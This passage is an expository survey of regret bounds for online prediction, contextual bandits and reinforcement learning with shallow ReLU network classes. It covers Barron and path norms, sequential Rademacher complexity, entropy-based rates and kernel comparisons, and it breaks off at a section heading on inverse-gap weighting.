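# Regret bounds for bandits, online prediction and reinforcement learning with neural network function classes, and the role of the class norm

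## What is regret, and what does the norm of a neural network class measure?

Regret is the total reward that the best fixed rule would have earned over a run of decisions, minus what the learner earned on the same run. It is the standard measure of performance in online prediction, bandit problems and much of the theory of reinforcement learning, which all study a learner that acts repeatedly and improves from what it observes. A regret bound is a theorem that caps regret after T rounds for every environment in some class. If the learner predicts with a neural network, that class consists of functions that networks can express, and the theorem requires a measure of how rich the class is. Much of the theory uses a norm, because the number of neurons is a poor measure of richness. The norm assigns each function a number that grows with the size of the weights a network needs to express it.

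### Three problems

In online prediction the learner commits in each round t to a predictor fₜ. The environment then reveals an input xₜ and an outcome yₜ, and the learner pays a loss ℓ(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ). Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, allow an adversary to pick the data, so no promise about the total loss itself is possible. What a theorem can control is the gap to the best member of a comparison class F:

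Regret = Σₜ ℓ(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ) − min over f in F of Σₜ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ).

Suppose F holds two weather forecasters, "always rain" and "always dry", and a wrong forecast has loss 1. A natural strategy for the learner is to copy whichever has the better record so far, and to forecast dry in a tie. If the weather alternates, starting with rain, this strategy is wrong every day. The records are tied before each rainy day, so the learner forecasts dry, and "always rain" is one ahead before each dry day, so the learner forecasts rain. After an even number T of days, the learner has made T mistakes and each forecaster in F has made T/2, so the regret is T/2. Choosing the forecaster with the best record is close to optimal for independent data, but here its regret grows in proportion to T.

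The forecaster at least learns whether it rained, whatever it predicted. A doctor who prescribes one treatment never finds out what the other would have done. This is bandit feedback: the learner picks an action aₜ and sees the reward of that action only. Write f⋆(x, a) for the unknown expected reward of action a for a patient with features x. The regret is then

Regret = Σₜ [max over a of f⋆(xₜ, a) − f⋆(xₜ, aₜ)].

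Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments with cure rates 0.6 and 0.5, ignoring the patient's features. The doctor tries each once and from then on prescribes whichever has the higher observed cure rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better treatment fails on its first patient and the worse one succeeds. The better treatment's observed rate is then zero and the other's stays above zero, so the doctor never prescribes the better one again. Each later round adds 0.1 to the regret in this case, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least 0.02(T − 2). Any method with better regret has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks inferior. With A treatments, it can try them all. If the action is a dose or a vector of doses, there are infinitely many actions, and the learner must infer the reward of those it has never taken from those it has.

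Episodic reinforcement learning adds consequences. An episode has H steps. At step h the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state s′ whose distribution depends on s and a. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state and step. Its value function Vₕ(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s and following π. Its Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π afterwards. For the best policy these two functions satisfy the Bellman optimality equations,

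Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′)],  V⋆ₕ(s) = max over a of Q⋆ₕ(s, a),

with value zero after the last step. They allow a computation backwards from the end of the episode.

Take H = 2 and a patient who comes twice. A quick remedy at the first visit earns 0.5 and leaves nothing to gain at the second. A slow remedy earns nothing at first, but with probability 0.8 the patient returns in a state where the second visit earns 1. The optimal Q-values at the first visit are 0.5 for the quick remedy and 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the slow one, so the optimal value is 0.8. A learner that grabs the immediate reward loses 0.3 in every episode. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, define regret over T episodes as the sum of exactly these shortfalls,

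Regret(T) = Σₜ [V⋆₁(s₁ᵗ) − V₁(s₁ᵗ) under the policy of episode t],

where s₁ᵗ is the state in which episode t begins. Values lie between 0 and H, so regret never exceeds HT, and a bound above HT carries no information.

### From regret to sample size

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. The loss per round then tends to zero, and the learner ends up doing about as well, on average, as the comparator. The exponent determines how long that takes. If regret is at most C·T^α with α below 1, the average per round is at most C·T^(α−1), and it falls to an accuracy ε once

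T ≥ (C/ε)^(1/(1−α)).

With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁴ rounds at α = 1/2, 10⁶ at α = 2/3 and 10⁸ at α = 3/4. At α = 9/10 it is 10²⁰, so a sublinear bound can still be of no practical use.

The constant C matters too, because by the same formula, doubling it multiplies the required number of rounds by 4 when α = 1/2 and by 16 when α = 3/4. In the theorems about neural network classes, C contains the norm of the unknown function, and in reinforcement learning it also contains powers of the episode length H. A factor of H² in front of T^(3/4) in the regret bound becomes a factor of H⁸ in the required number of episodes.

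A learner with low regret can also produce a single good rule at the end of the run. For independent data and a convex loss, Foster and Rakhlin show that the average of the T predictors has expected excess loss of at most regret/T. The learner chose fₜ before seeing round t, so its loss in that round is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on new data. By convexity, the averaged predictor's expected loss is no greater than the average of the individual predictors' expected losses. Finally, the comparator that is best on the realised data has a loss on those data no greater than that of the comparator that is best in expectation, so a regret bound against the first also holds against the second. The argument is even shorter in reinforcement learning. Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, note that a policy drawn uniformly from the T past ones falls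 short of optimal by exactly regret/T on average, when all episodes start from the same distribution.

Regret is measured relative to a comparator, so low regret means little when the comparator is poor, as both constant forecasters are in the weather example. A richer class F sets a more demanding benchmark, but it also makes learning harder because the learner has more functions to tell apart. The richness of a finite class is usually measured by the logarithm of the number of functions in it. This measure doesn't work for a network with real-valued weights, which can express infinitely many functions.

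### The path norm of a network

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, study two-layer networks on inputs x in the cube [0,1]^d. A network of width m is an average of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + cⱼ),

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), wⱼ is the vector of input weights of neuron j, cⱼ its bias and uⱼ its output weight. The path norm is the average size of a neuron:

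(1/m) Σⱼ |uⱼ| (‖wⱼ‖₁ + |cⱼ|),

with ‖w‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has output weight 4, input weights (1, −1) and bias 0. The second has output weight −2, input weights (0, 1) and bias −0.5. The network computes

f(x) = 2σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₂ − 0.5).

The neurons have sizes 4 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the path norm is their average, 11/2 = 5.5. Copying each neuron a thousand times raises the width from 2 to 2,000 and the number of weights from 8 to 8,000, but the function and the path norm stay the same because both are averages over the neurons. Adding a neuron with output weight zero also changes neither, provided the other two output weights are multiplied by 1.5 to offset dividing by 3 instead of 2. The sizes are then 12, 4.5 and 0, which again average 5.5.

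The path norm is computed from the weights, though, and different weights can produce the same function. For example, we can add two neurons that cancel, 10σ(x₁) and −10σ(x₁), and double the two original output weights because the width is now 4. The function stays the same, but the path norm becomes (16 + 6 + 10 + 10)/4 = 10.5. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) point out this dependence on the parameterisation in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. Rescaling a neuron, by multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number, changes neither the function nor the path norm.

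### The Barron norm of a function

To get a quantity that belongs to the function, take the cheapest way of writing it. E and colleagues replace the finite average by an expectation over a probability distribution ρ on the weights, in effect a network of infinite width, and define

The norm of f is ‖f‖ = inf E_ρ[ |u| (‖w‖₁ + |c|) ], where the infimum is over all probability distributions ρ of (u, w, c) such that f(x) = E_ρ[u σ(w·x + c)] for every x in the cube.

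This is the Barron norm, and the functions for which it is finite form the Barron space. A finite network is one such distribution, so a function's Barron norm never exceeds the path norm of any finite network that represents it. For the function above, the Barron norm is at most 5.5, regardless of which network represents it.

The definition implies that the Barron norm limits both the values and the slope of a function. On the cube, |w·x + c| is at most ‖w‖₁ + |c|, so a function f of Barron norm B takes values between −B and B. Because σ changes by no more than its argument does, f changes by at most B times the largest change in any input coordinate. But many bounded functions with gentle slopes have a very large Barron norm in high dimension.

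E and colleagues define a family of norms that use the p-th moment of the neuron size in place of the mean, and prove that for ReLU these norms are all equal. This holds because a neuron can be made larger and drawn proportionally less often without changing the function. In the example, the sizes are 8 and 3, each with probability 1/2. Rescaling both neurons to size 5.5 and drawing them with probabilities 8/11 and 3/11 gives the same function. Every neuron now has the same size, so the mean, the root mean square and the maximum are all 5.5.

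The Barron space is also exactly the set of functions that finite networks can approach while their path norms stay bounded. If networks of any width, all with path norm at most B, converge to a continuous function at every input, then that function has Barron norm at most B. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the space as the closure of the finite networks under the path norm. Their closure under uniform convergence, with no bound on the path norm, would contain all continuous functions, a class too rich to learn from any reasonable amount of data.

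### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

Much of the regret literature uses kernels because they allow exact computation. A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) such that, for any finite set of inputs, the matrix of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) has no negative eigenvalue. Every continuous kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions with an inner product in which the inner product of f with k(x, ·) equals f(x). For the kernel x·x′, the RKHS consists of the linear functions w·x, and the norm of such a function is the Euclidean length of w. Other kernels similarly give spaces of functions that are linear in richer sets of features.

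To get the random-feature kernel, fix a distribution π over input weights and biases with ‖w‖₁ + |c| = 1, and train only the output weights. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = E_π[σ(w·x + c) σ(w·x′ + c)].

The random-feature RKHS for a distribution π consists of the functions f(x) = E_π[u(w, c) σ(w·x + c)] with finite E_π[u²], and the norm of f is the smallest √E_π[u²] over such representations. Each representation is also allowed in the definition of the Barron norm, so the Barron norm of f is at most E_π|u|, which is at most √E_π[u²] by Jensen's inequality. The unit ball of the Barron space therefore contains the unit ball of the random-feature RKHS for every π. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) contains this argument in slightly different notation. E and colleagues add that the Barron space is the union of these Hilbert spaces over all π.

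The Barron space is large because it is a union of RKHSs, one for each distribution π. Suppose π puts equal weight on N neurons, linearly independent as functions, and the target is one of them. The output weight must then be N on that neuron and zero on the rest, so E_π|u| = 1 while √E_π[u²] = √N. With a million neurons, the Barron norm is at most 1 and the RKHS norm is 1,000. A learner with a fixed π has to spread its features over every direction the target might use, and there are very many of these in high dimension. Liu and colleagues (2024) cite results that kernel methods need a number of samples exponential in d to approximate a single ReLU neuron.

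The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes networks in which all the weights train but none moves far. Long and Han give the two-layer version, with no biases, a factor 1/√m instead of 1/m, and random starting weights: output weights from a standard normal distribution, input weights from a normal distribution with covariance I/d. If the weights stay near the start, the network is close to a linear function of its weights, and the features of that linear function are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The derivative for an output weight is σ(w·x)/√m. The derivative for an input weight vector is u σ′(w·x) x/√m, where σ′ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise. Multiply the features at x by those at x′, sum over the neurons and let m go to infinity:

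k(x, x′) = E_w[ σ(w·x) σ(w·x′) + (x·x′) σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′) ].

The first term is a random-feature kernel, and the second comes from the movement of the input weights. In this limit a fully trained network approximates kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a multiple of the squared RKHS norm.

The Barron space does not contain the NTK space, and the Jensen argument does not extend to the NTK. *An L^2 Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (Long, Han and E, 2021) calls the NTK space much smaller than the Barron space, which is fair for high-dimensional targets such as single neurons. To see why inclusion fails, take two unit vectors at a small angle θ. The second term of the kernel makes the squared distance between their features about θ/π, so some function in the NTK unit ball changes by about √(θ/π) from one vector to the other. A function of Barron norm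 B can change by at most Bθ. For any fixed B, √(θ/π) exceeds Bθ once θ is small enough, so no Barron ball contains the NTK unit ball, and a bound for one class does not automatically cover the other.

### Several spaces share the name

"Barron space" can refer to different function classes in different theorems. Barron's original papers in the 1990s defined their class through the Fourier transform f̂ of a function, without reference to neurons. They used an integral of the type ∫ (1 + |ξ|)^s |f̂(ξ)| dξ with s = 1, which is small if the function has little energy at high frequencies. E and colleagues named their space after Barron and remark that their norm is different.

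Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, showed how the versions relate on bounded domains. They compare the Fourier spaces with two infinite-width spaces, one built from ReLU neurons and one from step functions that jump from 0 to 1. The step-function space strictly contains the ReLU space, since it includes discontinuous functions and every function in the ReLU space has bounded slope. It also contains the Fourier space with s = 1 because, as Barron showed, every function in that space is a weighted average of step-function neurons over a probability distribution. The ReLU space contains the Fourier space with s = 2 but not the one for any smaller s. So a function can meet Barron's original condition (s = 1) and still have infinite Barron norm in the sense of E and colleagues. The paper by E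 and colleagues bounds the ReLU norm by twice the sum of a second-order Fourier integral, ‖∇f(0)‖₁ and |f(0)|.

Recent papers still disagree on what "Barron space" means. *Time-Frequency Analysis for Neural Networks* (2025) defines it by the Fourier integral alone, and *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (2025) uses the name for a Fourier space and gives infinitely wide networks a separate symbol. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) warns that it is unclear how the Fourier norm depends on dimension, and that on a bounded domain even the norm of a constant function is a non-trivial research question. The infinite-width definitions also differ from one another, though less. Long and colleagues leave out the biases and place the inputs on a sphere, and they concede that some continuous functions on the sphere are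 then out of reach. The 2022 reinforcement learning paper by Liu and colleagues uses the ReLU version with biases, as defined above. A wide network can also have a different limit, such as the NTK. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (2020) stresses that the initialisation of the weights determines which limit is the right one.

### What a norm bound gives: data and width

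Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, give each a random sign ξᵢ by a fair coin flip, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs:

Rad = (1/n) E[ sup over f in the class of Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

The class of all functions with values between −B and B fits any pattern of signs on distinct inputs perfectly. Its complexity is B however large n is, and no amount of data helps. For functions of Barron norm at most B, E and colleagues prove

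Rad ≤ 2B √(2 ln(2d)/n).

For independent data, this quantity controls the gap between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss on new data, for all functions in the class at once.

The bound does not depend on width because each function in the class is an average of neurons with mean size at most B. The function's agreement with the random signs is the average of its neurons' agreements, and an average is at most its largest term. So the supremum over networks of any width is at most B times the supremum over a single neuron of size 1. A standard contraction inequality removes the ReLU with an extra factor of 2, leaving a linear function whose weights have absolute sum at most 1. Its agreement with the signs is largest when all the weight is on one coordinate. This leaves the largest of about 2d random sums, each of order √n, and taking the maximum contributes only a factor of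 √(2 ln(2d)).

For B = 5.5, d = 100 and n = 10⁶, the bound is about 0.036. Raising d to 10,000 increases it to 0.049, and widening the network from ten neurons to ten million does not change it. Doubling B doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. The bound grows this slowly with d only if B is fixed, and the B that a given reward or value function requires may itself grow quickly with d.

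Width does matter for approximation. If we draw m neurons independently from a distribution ρ that represents f with nearly the smallest norm, and average them, the expected output at each input x is f(x). The variance is at most about B²/m, because after the rebalancing described earlier no neuron has size much above B. The mean-square error, averaged over the draws, is therefore at most about B²/m, so at least one draw has an error that small. E and colleagues prove a squared error of at most 3B²/m for a network whose path norm is also at most 2B. By this bound, about 9,100 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 at B = 5.5, whether the input has two dimensions or two thousand. This error is an average over some distribution of inputs, and the error at a particular input can be much larger, which becomes a serious problem once a learner chooses its own inputs.

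For a network fitted to n noisy observations with a penalty on the path norm, Long and Han report a root-mean-square error of order B(m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/4)), up to logarithms. The two terms balance when the width m is about √n, and adding more neurons barely improves the guarantee. The result applies to the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, which Long and Han say has no known efficient method of computation. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe optimisation over the Barron space as NP-hard in general.

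## How does a norm bound become a regret bound when the learner sees every outcome?

The complexity bound for functions of Barron norm at most B requires inputs that do not depend on the random signs. In online prediction, the adversary can choose each input after seeing everything that came before, so some classes that are easy to learn from independent data become impossible to learn. ReLU networks with a bounded norm remain learnable, and for shallow ones the regret has the same exponent of T as for independent data, up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms are mostly missing, because the sharpest proofs show that a good learner exists without giving one that a computer could run.

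### Step functions and the bisecting adversary

The thresholds on [0,1] are the functions that equal 1 for x ≤ θ and 0 for larger x. A learner can quickly find a good θ from independent data, and the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the class shrinks like 1/√n. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) uses thresholds as the standard example of a class that an adversary can make unlearnable. The adversary plays x₁ = 1/2 and flips a fair coin for the outcome. If the outcome is 1, every θ ≥ 1/2 fits it, and the next input is 3/4. If the outcome is 0, the next input is 1/4. Each new input bisects the interval of thresholds that still fit the past outcomes. No learner can predict a fair coin, so the learner makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds. Some threshold fits all T outcomes, so the expected regret is T/2.

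A threshold is a single neuron with a step activation, so it has norm 1 in the step-function space described earlier. A norm bound in that space therefore gives no guarantee on online regret. A bound on the ReLU norm helps because it limits slope. A ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of length 1/L requires a Barron norm of at least L. With such ramps in place of steps, the adversary can bisect only about log₂ L times before the remaining ramps take intermediate values that match neither outcome. Rakhlin and colleagues note that the ramps are learnable online for every finite L, as is the larger class of all bounded functions on an interval with slope at most L.

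### From a sample to a tree

The bisecting strategy is a binary tree with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and so on. In general, a tree of depth T assigns an input xₜ(ε₁, …, εₜ₋₁) to each sequence of earlier signs. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class F is its best average agreement with random signs on the worst tree:

SRad(F) = sup over trees x of E[ sup over f in F of (1/T) Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ(ε)) ].

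If all nodes on the same level carry the same input, this is the ordinary complexity of a fixed sample. On the bisecting tree, for every sequence of signs, some threshold function equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1. The supremum is then the fraction of positive signs, whose expectation is 1/2 for every T.

Rakhlin and colleagues prove that for a loss that is convex in the prediction and has slope at most L, some learner achieves

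Regret ≤ 2LT · SRad(F)

against every adversary. Here the learner sees xₜ before predicting, and the outcomes, the predictions and the functions in F all lie in a common bounded interval. The proof first uses convexity to replace each difference in loss, ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ), by a linear upper bound sₜ(ŷₜ − f(xₜ)) with sₜ between −L and L. The minimax theorem then allows a change in the order of play: the adversary announces a probability distribution for sₜ, and the learner predicts afterwards. Since the learner now has the easier task, predicting f(xₜ) for the eventual best f can only increase the bound. What remains is the supremum over f of Σₜ (E[sₜ] − sₜ) f(xₜ), a sum of mean-zero fluctuations. An independent copy of sₜ in place of its mean makes each fluctuation symmetric, so a random sign εₜ changes nothing. The adversary may choose xₜ in response to the earlier signs, and these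 choices form the tree.

For absolute loss there is a matching lower bound. An adversary can follow the worst-case tree and set each outcome to +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Every prediction between −1 and 1 then has an expected loss of 1 per round, while the expected total loss of the best function in hindsight is T · SRad(F) below the learner's. Minimax regret, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee, therefore lies between T · SRad(F) and twice that, so a better analysis can improve the upper bound by at most a factor of 2.

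### How the layers' norms enter

To bound the complexity of a deep network, build the class layer by layer. The first layer F₁ contains the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖₁ ≤ B₁. Layer i contains the functions Σⱼ wⱼ σ(fⱼ(x)) with every fⱼ in the previous layer and ‖w‖₁ ≤ Bᵢ. Rakhlin and colleagues assume that σ takes values in [−1, 1] and vanishes at zero. For an activation of slope at most 1, their argument gives

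SRad(Fᵢ) ≤ 16 Bᵢ Λ · SRad(Fᵢ₋₁),  Λ = 1 + 4√2 (ln(eT²))^(3/2).

The factor Bᵢ comes from the output weights, and the number of neurons doesn't matter for the same reason as with independent data. Allowing negative output weights introduces a factor of 2, and removing the activation introduces the remaining 8Λ. The corresponding contraction step for independent data has no logarithm, and Rakhlin and colleagues left open whether the logarithm is necessary on trees.

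For linear functions on inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most B₁√(2 ln(2d)/T). Multiplying the factors for a network with k layers gives

SRad(F_k) ≤ B₁ √(2 ln(2d)/T) · (16 B₂ Λ) ··· (16 B_k Λ).

The regret bound contains the product of the layer norms, and each layer after the first multiplies the bound by another factor of order (log T)^(3/2). At any fixed depth, the bound grows like √T up to logarithms, but five layers with norm 3 each multiply it by 3⁵ = 243.

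A Barron ball is the two-layer case, although ReLU is unbounded and the theorem does not cover it directly. Rescale every neuron so that ‖w‖₁ + |c| = 1, and treat the bias as a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. On the cube the argument of each ReLU then lies between −1 and 1, so capping the activation at 1 changes nothing. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = B, the regret bound becomes

Regret ≤ 32 L B Λ √(2T ln(2d + 2)),

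which is of order B√(T log d) apart from the factor (log T)^(3/2).

The main term has the right order. Suppose the inputs are vectors of random bits, each outcome is +B or −B by a coin flip, and the loss is absolute. Every prediction between −B and B then has expected loss B in each round. The d functions B·xᵢ all have Barron norm at most B, and for large T the best of them has a total loss about B√(T ln d / 2) below the learner's. No learner can avoid regret of that order, even on these independent data.

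The constants are a different matter. For T = 10⁶ and d = 100, the upper bound is about 45 times the trivial bound of 2LBT, and it falls below the trivial bound only after about nine billion rounds. A cruder argument gives a useful bound much sooner. It combines the definition of the Barron norm with exponential weights, a method that keeps a weight on each of N experts and lowers it exponentially as the expert's losses accumulate. Take a grid of N neurons such that every neuron of size 1 is within ε of one of them at every input. A grid with N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^(d+1) is enough, and replacing the neurons of a function of norm B by grid neurons changes its values by at most Bε. If the experts are the grid neurons and their negatives, scaled by B, the standard bound for exponential weights gives

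Regret ≤ LB√(2T ln(2N)) + LBTε.

With ε = 1/√T, this bound is of order LB√(dT log T), which has √d in place of √(log d). For T = 10⁶ and d = 100, it is about 0.04·LB per round, compared with the trivial bound of 2LB. The algorithm is explicit, but its grid may need about 10³³³ neurons.

### Why squared loss allows less regret

For absolute loss even two constant forecasters force regret of order √T. Squared loss is more favourable, as a short calculation shows. If an outcome y has mean μ, then

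(μ − y)² − (f − y)² = 2(y − μ)(f − μ) − (f − μ)².

The left side is the advantage of a competitor f over the prediction μ. The first term on the right is noise proportional to the distance |f − μ|, and the second is a guaranteed loss proportional to its square. Over many rounds, this loss outweighs any gain from noise if f is far from the mean μ, so only functions near μ can add much to the regret. This is why the best regret against a finite class is of order ln|F|, with no √T.

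For an infinite class, the number of functions at each resolution determines the rate. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, count them on trees. A sequential cover at scale β is a set of trees of real numbers such that, for every f in the class and every path, some tree in the set is within β of the values of f along that path, in root mean square. The sequential entropy is the logarithm of the size of the smallest cover, on the worst tree of inputs. If it grows no faster than β^(−p), the minimax regret is at most of order

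T^(p/(2+p)) for p < 2,  √T log T for p = 2,  T^(1−1/p) for p > 2.

The proof for p < 2 splits the problem at a scale γ. Functions farther apart than γ behave like a finite class and cost the entropy at γ. Functions closer together than γ still cost √T times an integral of the square root of the entropy, but only over scales below γ. With outcomes between −Y and Y, the bound has the form

Regret ≤ 32Y² · entropy(γ) + 12Y√T ∫₀^γ √entropy(δ) dδ.

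A smaller γ raises the first term and lowers the second, and choosing γ to balance them gives the exponent p/(2+p). For p > 2, the integral diverges at zero, so the finest scales dominate and the curvature of the loss no longer helps.

### How many shallow ReLU networks are there?

To find p for a Barron ball, start with approximation. Averaging m randomly drawn neurons gives a root-mean-square error of order B/√m, but an adversary can play exactly the inputs where the error is largest. The bound therefore has to hold at every input. Siegel (2023), in *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, proves such a bound, with a better exponent than random sampling gives. For every function in the ball there is a network of m neurons, with output weights of total absolute size at most B, whose error at every input is at most

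C_d · B · m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The proof chooses neurons so that their errors cancel, instead of drawing them independently. Two nearby inputs lie on the same side of the kink for most neurons, so the proof can bound the error everywhere by bounding it on a finite set of inputs. Siegel measures input weights by Euclidean length for inputs in a ball, whereas the Barron norm here uses the 1-norm for inputs in a cube. This difference affects only the constant C_d.

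A network of m neurons can be written down to this accuracy with about m log m bits, since each weight needs only a number of digits proportional to log m. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks*, give the general form of this counting argument. Solving for the width that achieves a uniform error β shows that the entropy of the ball is at most of order

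(B/β)^p,  p = 2d/(d+3),

up to logarithms. Siegel and Xu also prove that no shorter description is possible, even if the error only has to be small in mean square. They construct many functions in the ball, each varying along a single direction in a narrow strip, that are nearly orthogonal to one another. A cover in the uniform norm works on every tree, because it works at every input, so the sequential entropy is no larger than the uniform one.

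The entropy also improves the bound for Lipschitz losses. Since p is below 2 in every dimension, the integral of the square root of the entropy converges at zero, so the regret is at most C_d·LB√T with no power of log T. This removes the factor Λ but introduces a constant C_d whose dependence on d is unspecified.

### The exponent for squared loss

Inserting (B/β)^p into the bound for squared loss and choosing γ = (Y²B^p/T)^(1/(2+p)) makes both terms of order Y^(4/(2+p)) · B^(2p/(2+p)) · T^(p/(2+p)). With p = 2d/(d+3), this is

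Regret ≤ C_d · Y^((2d+6)/(2d+3)) · B^(2d/(2d+3)) · T^(d/(2d+3)),

again up to logarithms. The result combines Rakhlin and Sridharan's theorem with the entropy bounds; neither line of work states it in this form. It assumes that the outcomes stay in a fixed range while B varies. If the outcomes are themselves as large as B, the powers of Y and B add up to B², as they must for a squared loss.

The table compares Barron balls with the class of all functions with bounded slope, whose entropy grows like β^(−d). The fourth column omits constants, which may grow with d.

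| Input dimension d | Entropy exponent p | Regret for a Barron ball | Its value at T = 10⁶, B = Y = 1 | Regret with bounded slope only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | B^(2/3) T^(1/3) | 100 | T^(2/3) |
| 10 | 1.54 | B^0.87 T^0.43 | about 410 | T^0.90 |
| 100 | 1.94 | B^0.99 T^0.49 | about 900 | T^0.99 |

A bound on the slope alone gives a very weak regret guarantee in ten dimensions, whereas a bound B on the Barron norm keeps the regret exponent below 1/2 in any dimension. Doubling B multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by 2^p, which is 2 for d = 3 and about 2.9 for d = 10.

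Dividing by T gives an average regret of order T^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). Parhi and Nowak obtained the same exponent for batch learning, where the best achievable mean-square error over shallow ReLU classes from n independent noisy observations is of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithms. This is n^(−2/3) for d = 3 and n^(−13/23) ≈ n^(−0.57) for d = 10. The online exponent cannot be improved, because a learner with a smaller regret exponent could average its predictors and beat the best achievable batch rate. Rakhlin and Sridharan's own lower bound for p < 2 concerns a slightly modified class, so it does not apply to the Barron ball itself.

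Regret can be much smaller when some function in the class predicts the outcomes almost exactly. Let L* be the total squared loss of the best function in the class. For p < 2, Rakhlin and Sridharan prove a regret bound of order √(L* log T) + log T for a learner that knows L* in advance, if the entropy in the maximum norm along each path grows at the same rate as before. The uniform cover of a Barron ball satisfies this condition, again up to logarithms. If some function in the ball fits every outcome exactly, then L* = 0 and the learner's total loss is polylogarithmic in T. With ordinary noise, L* grows in proportion to T and the earlier bound is better.

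### Algorithms

The proofs that use the minimax theorem show that a learner exists but do not construct it. Rakhlin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm for learning neural networks in the online model, and that it was unclear whether an efficient method could achieve their bounds. Rakhlin and Sridharan later gave a formula for the prediction under squared loss. In each round, the learner computes how badly the rest of the game could go if the outcome were +Y and if it were −Y, then divides the difference between the two values by 4Y to get its prediction. This achieves the optimal rates, but computing each value involves a supremum over all trees of future inputs and all functions in the class, which is not feasible in general.

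Vovk had earlier used the entropy more constructively. The learner lists finitely many functions, chosen so that every function in the class is within ε of a listed one at every input, and runs an aggregating algorithm over the list. Rakhlin and Sridharan give the resulting regret as Tε plus the entropy at ε, which leads to T^(p/(1+p)). For a Barron ball this is T^(1/2) in three dimensions and T^0.61 in ten, worse than the optimal T^(1/3) and T^0.43. The list is also very long. For d = 3, T = 10⁶ and B = 1, ignoring constants, ε is 0.001 and the list has about e^1000 functions.

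Vovk's other approach, defensive forecasting, uses the geometry of the function space instead of its entropy. It requires a uniformly convex norm, meaning that if two functions of norm 1 are far apart, the norm of their midpoint must be below 1 by a definite margin. Hilbert spaces have this property and the Barron space does not. For example, the functions x₁ and x₂ both have Barron norm 1 on the cube, and their difference has norm 2. Their midpoint (x₁ + x₂)/2 also has norm 1, because it rises by 1 when both coordinates rise by 1.

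Simple and efficient algorithms exist for an RKHS. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, the ball of radius B has sequential complexity at most B/√T, and online gradient descent attains regret of order LB√T for convex losses. For squared loss, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster modifies ridge regression by adding the current input to the regularised covariance matrix before predicting. For linear functions f(x) = w·x in d dimensions, Rakhlin and Sridharan derive a regret bound of order λ‖w‖² + dY² log(T/(λd)), where λ is the regularisation strength. In the kernel version, the logarithm of a determinant of the kernel matrix replaces d log T. These methods apply unchanged to the random-feature kernel and the NTK, as long as the comparator has a small norm in the corresponding RKHS.

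Online gradient descent and kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel can have much higher regret on the Barron ball than the best learner. Both predict with combinations of k(xₛ, ·) over past inputs xₛ, which span a subspace of at most T dimensions that depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes. Siegel and Xu prove that, for every n-dimensional subspace, some function in the unit Barron ball has a root-mean-square approximation error of at least c_d·n^(−3/(2d)). Their nearly orthogonal functions also show that the error is about that large for a randomly chosen one of them. Suppose the adversary picks such a function at random, draws inputs uniformly, and reports the function's values without noise. The squared error is then at least of order T^(−3/d) in every round, so the regret of any such kernel learner is at least of order T^(1−3/d). In ten dimensions this is T^0.7, compared with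 the T^0.43 that some learner achieves and the polylogarithmic regret possible on these noiseless data. Whether gradient training of all the weights can close that gap is a separate question about optimisation.

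## How does this carry over to choosing among a few actions?

When the number of actions, A, is small, a learner can turn any online regression method into a bandit algorithm. The bandit regret over T rounds is then at most of order √(ATR), where R is the regression method's regret under squared loss. For reward functions of bounded Barron norm, this bound is of order T^(3/4) or slightly better in every dimension.

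The doctor's problem with A treatments is known as a contextual bandit. Rewards here are between 0 and 1. In each round, an adversary picks the features xₜ and may base them on everything that came before. But the mean reward of treatment aₜ must always be f⋆(xₜ, aₜ) for one fixed function f⋆ in the class, an assumption called realizability.

### Inverse-gap weighting

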